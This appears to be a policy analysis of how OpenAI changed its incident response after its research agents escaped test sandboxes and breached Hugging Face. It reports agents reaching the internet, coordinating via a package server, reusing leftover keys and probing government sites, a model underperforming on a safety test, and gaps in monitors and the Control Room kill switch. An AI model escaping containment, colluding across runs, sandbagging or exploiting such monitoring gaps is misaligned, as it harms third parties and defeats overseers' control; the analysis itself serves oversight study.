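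Newsom's office also defended the law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law's built-in review is narrower than this implies. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to reconsider that themselves.

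OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and there is no sign that legislators have since changed the incident definition. In September OpenAI backed four other California bills, which the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes as dealing with independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening for biological threats. The state's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until 2027. It will combine and anonymise the information, so readers may learn little beyond how many incidents the state reviewed.

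### How wide should the definition be?

The events most worth reporting often cause no harm. No outside company is known to have been harmed before staff saw the message board in May, and OpenAI still had more than six weeks to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A law that requires reports only after injury or $1 billion in damage does not cover this kind of warning.

But a duty to report everything would also fail, because models cheat so often in training that an agency could not find the important reports among the rest. The number of reports depends heavily on how legislators define an incident. California says OpenAI has admitted to 80-odd losses of control, and a small office could handle a report on each, even if several other companies sent as many. A definition based on a model crossing a security boundary, such as reaching the internet when it should have no access, might therefore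 catch near misses without overwhelming the agency.

A broad duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its first three break-ins because it chose to search its old test runs. If every discovery starts a reporting deadline and creates evidence for a lawsuit, a company's lawyers may prefer a smaller search. SB 53 has this weakness even with its narrow definition, because developers only have to report incidents they discover. The best argument for OpenAI's proposal is that a duty to monitor would make it harder for companies to avoid reporting by not looking. The proposal would work best alongside a wider definition of what to report.

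To make companies less afraid of reporting, the European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts this will hold in practice. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't prevent the state from using them against the company that filed them. The EU also asks for data on near misses, but only when a developer can reasonably connect them to a serious incident that it is already reporting.

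### A separate channel for near misses

Aviation deals with this problem by treating near misses separately from accidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

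The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally can't use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Airlines still have to report accidents to federal investigators.

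A similar reporting system for AI could let an engineer report a strange message board without first deciding whether it was a critical safety incident. The body receiving the report could warn other developers. This happened informally in July, when Anthropic told its testing contractor, Irregular, about a fault that also affected three competitors.

People who report incidents would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who made a mistake, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Readers would almost immediately recognize OpenAI in an anonymous account of 1,200 agents sharing a message board. The body receiving the reports would need to share the technical fault and leave out most of the story, which would make its warnings less useful. Victims and the public would also learn nothing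 from a confidential channel, so developers would still need a separate duty to report actual break-ins.

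## What companies changed after incidents, and the evidence that it works

After an incident, a company can repair only the fault, or it can also revise the assumptions that made the fault dangerous. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called these single-loop and double-loop learning. A thermostat is the usual example of single-loop learning, because it turns on the heating when a room gets cold but can't determine whether it was set to the right temperature.

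On 5 July 2026 OpenAI replaced the package server that its agents had taken over. It assumed that this made its tests safe and restarted them, but agents were soon back on the internet. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI revised several of its assumptions as well as making repairs. Most of the public evidence about such revisions concerns OpenAI, and nearly all of it comes from the company itself.

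| What OpenAI seems to have assumed before the break-in | What it changed |
|---|---|
| A closed test environment will hold the model | Several barriers, plus monitoring of all frontier research models |
| A problem is either a safety incident or a security incident | One protocol for misbehaving models, involving both kinds of staff |
| A run continues unless someone shows that it is dangerous | After a severe alert, staff should pause the run unless they can show the alert is false |
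| Researchers' own programs will stop a model when told to | A central system can cut off any research job |
| Only security breaches need publicity | OpenAI may disclose misbehaviour that harmed nobody |

### A protocol for misbehaving models

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said it was adding to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. The protocol will use severity-based triggers to define which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level. OpenAI gave three examples: a model trying to get round a boundary, coordinating with agents in other runs without permission, and bypassing another company's security controls.

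OpenAI also promised a procedure for handling alerts from monitors and employees, and a more specific list of which teams must take part. It will decide who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. For training, it plans separate thresholds for when staff must contain a problem at once, correct it during the run, or fix it before the next run.

These changes would fill most of the gaps in the summary OpenAI published in May. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package server as a message board, and under the new triggers that should have been enough to escalate. Someone with clear authority would also have had to approve the restart on 7 July.

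However, all three examples describe events that had just happened. A model that deliberately did badly on a safety test, as GPT-6 Astra did when told to, would not obviously match any of them. OpenAI can add more triggers, but it will have to anticipate some incidents it hasn't had. It also wrote much of the protocol in the future tense, and the plan itself is private. Birkland warned that people mistake a report on lessons for evidence of learning, and that warning applies here until OpenAI shows that staff have used the protocol.

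### The 30-minute rule

In its most specific commitment, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous run might therefore continue for about an hour after it is first detected. On 19 July, responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert.

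The change of default probably matters more than the number of minutes. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The new default also helps an engineer who halts an expensive run, because she is following a rule rather than defending a hunch.

But staff still have to decide what counts as a false positive. On 27 June, the responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing and saw no need to stop them. Under the new rule, one engineer might treat the same alert as confirmed and pause the run, while another might dismiss it because the agents were only taking a hacking test.

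False alarms will also make the rule hard to follow. Suppose that monitors check a million runs a week, of which ten are dangerous. If they catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in a thousand harmless runs, staff will receive about 1,000 false alerts and nine real ones each week. Pausing for every doubtful case would be very disruptive, and people would learn to dismiss alerts quickly.

By November, OpenAI no longer left staff to decide whether to pause work when a research model reaches the internet. The system now pauses the work and alerts security staff automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

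### Control Room

Deciding to stop a model is of little use if nobody can find every copy of it. In July, OpenAI was still shutting down versions of its research model nine days after linking its agents to the break-in. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and gets an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the check fails and the model produces no more output for it.

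Output stops at most 35 seconds after the instruction. The system stores permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests, so a job can keep using an old permission until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers write many separate programs and change them often. That looks like a sensible response to a known weakness. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers often modified internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of every change. Reuters' sources said employees had raised security concerns with executives and the board. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its internal tools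 and keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems.

Control Room also blocks output if it breaks down or an attacker disables it. At launch this applied only to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room can't stop models running outside the system, and OpenAI says it constantly checks for them.

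Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. The researcher's program may keep running, and so may any software an agent has installed on someone else's computer. In July, agents regained control of OpenAI's package server with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Responders would still have to find and revoke such keys after using Control Room.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitor gives the instruction. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to an intervention.

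### Safety cases and outside assessors

Every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a written argument like the one BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod aircraft. Anyone writing one for ExploitGym would have had to explain why agents that could fetch software from a shared server could not reach the internet through it. In June, they might have answered in good faith that the server only supplied software. But a colleague had already seen disallowed internet access, so a reviewer who asked around could have found out that the answer was wrong.

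OpenAI's safety cases could still become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod aircraft's did, because the company runs so many research jobs that staff will be tempted to approve near-identical cases without much thought. The share of cases reviewers reject would be a useful clue to how closely they read them.

OpenAI also signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for outside assessments, which it says will complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Apollo gets access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, so it can check much more than whether the documentation is complete.

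OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Sam Altman had promised assessors the same access as employees. But only two of the assessing organisations seem allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

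Reading a company's internal Slack messages would matter a great deal for judging its incident response, because they are the obvious place to see whether staff now pass on warnings to the people who need them. It may not matter much for testing whether a model behaves well.

### Replaying July

OpenAI has tested its new monitoring on the records of the Hugging Face break-in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in this test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

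This is better than finding out eight days after the break-in began, but the test was easy. In its shorter account of 26 August, OpenAI said it had used what it learned from the investigation to make a monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. If the monitor in the replay included those improvements, it was tested on behaviour it had been improved to catch. Failing would be alarming, but passing doesn't show how well the monitor would do in a different incident.

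OpenAI seems to have based the 30 hours on an escape that probably happened on 9 July, when agents broke out of the sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine it ran on. But agents had first got back onto the internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after they got online would have come about 75 hours before the extraction. The later event may be a fair definition of escaping a sandbox, but the result doesn't show whether the monitoring would have caught the earlier internet access.

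Recorded agents can't adapt to a new monitor either. The July agents made little effort to hide their intentions, whereas OpenAI admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. A replay also can't test whether staff would act on an alert, which they failed to do in June.

OpenAI had used the same method before, also on known failures. In July, it described replaying a small set of cases in which an internal model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

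For a fairer test, OpenAI could improve the monitors using half of the many incidents found in its review of old runs, then test them on the other half. It could also ask an outside team to stage an unfamiliar kind of escape without telling the people on call.

### The incident of 20 September

A real incident came closer to that test. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service. DNS normally translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use.

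Monitoring detected the incident within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to an alert | About 11 days after the restart | Within 15 minutes |
| From the alert to stopping runs | 5.5 hours until the first stops | About 2.5 hours |
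| How far the agents got | Into Hugging Face's production systems | Limited internet access, used to question a chatbot |

Detection improved greatly. This is much stronger evidence than the replay because OpenAI could not have tuned its monitors to an incident that hadn't happened yet. But one incident can't show how many others the monitors miss, and an agent that used the same route more discreetly might have gone unnoticed.

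The time taken to stop the run improved far less. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause a run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false, yet this run continued for over two hours. Staff missed the deadline if the alert counted as one of the most severe. It may not have, but reaching the internet from an environment that should have blocked it certainly looks like crossing a critical security boundary. If the delay came from deciding whether to stop, Control Room would have made little difference.

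On 18 August, OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that one compromised service could not by itself open a way to the internet. A month later, those controls failed when a single configuration error allowed limited internet access. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Removing that access changed an assumption as well as fixing the error, which OpenAI had failed to do on 5 July.

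The September pause is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop valuable work before anyone gets hurt. In July it had restarted its cyber tests after two days. But the Associated Press connected the September pause with OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government sites, so the chatbot incident may not have been the only reason. Regulators and the press were also watching the company closely by then. It is harder to know how OpenAI would respond to a similar alert in a quieter year, with a rival about to release a better model.

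All these times come from OpenAI, and no outside investigator has published a check of them.

### What OpenAI now promises to disclose

OpenAI's disclosure policy grew out of a case it had not disclosed. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew about it. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI then promised a disclosure framework, which it published on 16 September with six reports of past misbehaviour.

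Any employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams, who place it in one of three tracks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the deadlines:

| Track | Public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, especially involving third parties | Can take longer |

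OpenAI's policy can cover a case that caused no harm and shows no wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. It can therefore include near misses that California's SB 53 leaves out. One of the six reports described agents using OpenAI's package server to exchange answers between separate training runs, a kind of warning that nobody outside the company received before July.

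The deadlines are weakest for the incidents in which outsiders have the most at stake. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone into its track for larger investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). These investigations take longer, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for a short first notice and publish the full account later.

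OpenAI discussed incidents again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, under the heading "Incident Response and Disclosure". According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI will investigate whenever a safeguard fails, even if no one is harmed, and will disclose the failure when possible and appropriate. It will look for cases itself instead of waiting for employees to report them. If staff disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

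OpenAI's promise to investigate is broad and has no obvious exception, but what it discloses depends on what it considers appropriate. Sending disputes to the advisory group at least prevents one manager from quietly suppressing a case. But company leadership appoints the group, so OpenAI still decides which of its own cases to disclose. It could reduce this problem by publishing how many cases employees proposed and the group rejected, without describing them.

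OpenAI has used the policy since September, for example to report that a model in training bypassed access controls on a government statistics site. It also hopes to agree on more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### The missing framework

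On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

Three months later, OpenAI appears not to have published the new version. The posts listed under its *Safety* heading from 7 October to 9 November include Control Room and new rules for how its models should behave, but no new framework. According to EconoTimes, in mid-November OpenAI was still using the 2025 version's categories to rate a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High or Critical.

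OpenAI has put most of its new safeguards in blog posts and a technical report, so it could monitor fewer runs next year, or give staff two hours instead of 30 minutes, without breaking any rule in its framework. There is a case for waiting to publish a new framework, because one published in August would have been out of date after the September incident and OpenAI was still finding out which controls worked. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggested in August that the real test would be whether the next framework made the emergency safeguards permanent.

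Even then, California could not enforce them under SB 53 unless OpenAI also added them to its Frontier Governance Framework.

### What the changes cost, and whether they will last

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and said on 18 August that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The two-week pause and the September halt covered different work, but together they total 25 days in the roughly ten weeks after OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in. One Reuters source said the company moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said that month, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

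Monitoring continually uses extra computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing carries the 20% overhead. If half did, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI also accepts that demanding stronger evidence of safety slows its releases.

These precautions may disrupt a company much less than another break-in would, but they do so every day, while the break-in may never happen. A rival that skips them can train more or release sooner. This pressure is real, since Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause when competitors were close.

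Some of the changes are more likely to last than others. Control Room should be cheap to keep now that OpenAI has built it, and removing it would take work. Monitoring every run is a constant expense, and managers can cut it back gradually without anyone outside noticing. The 30-minute rule could fade without anyone deciding to drop it, if staff find that their managers resent the pauses.

Companies could relieve the pressure by agreeing to slow down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing the industry's development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continuing rapidly. In late November, according to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman called for common capability limits based partly on perplexity. OpenAI has released data on how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which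 thezvi considers an excellent sign. Other companies would need to publish comparable figures before anyone could use them to set a limit.

Shared capability limits would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The research model behind most of it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, so a limit low enough to stop the test might also have blocked that release. The agents were dangerous partly because they faced impossible tasks with few safeguards and little monitoring. An agreement to monitor every test of a frontier model, and to stop testing after an unexplained escape, would address those conditions more directly. It would also spread the cost of monitoring across competitors who might otherwise gain by avoiding it.
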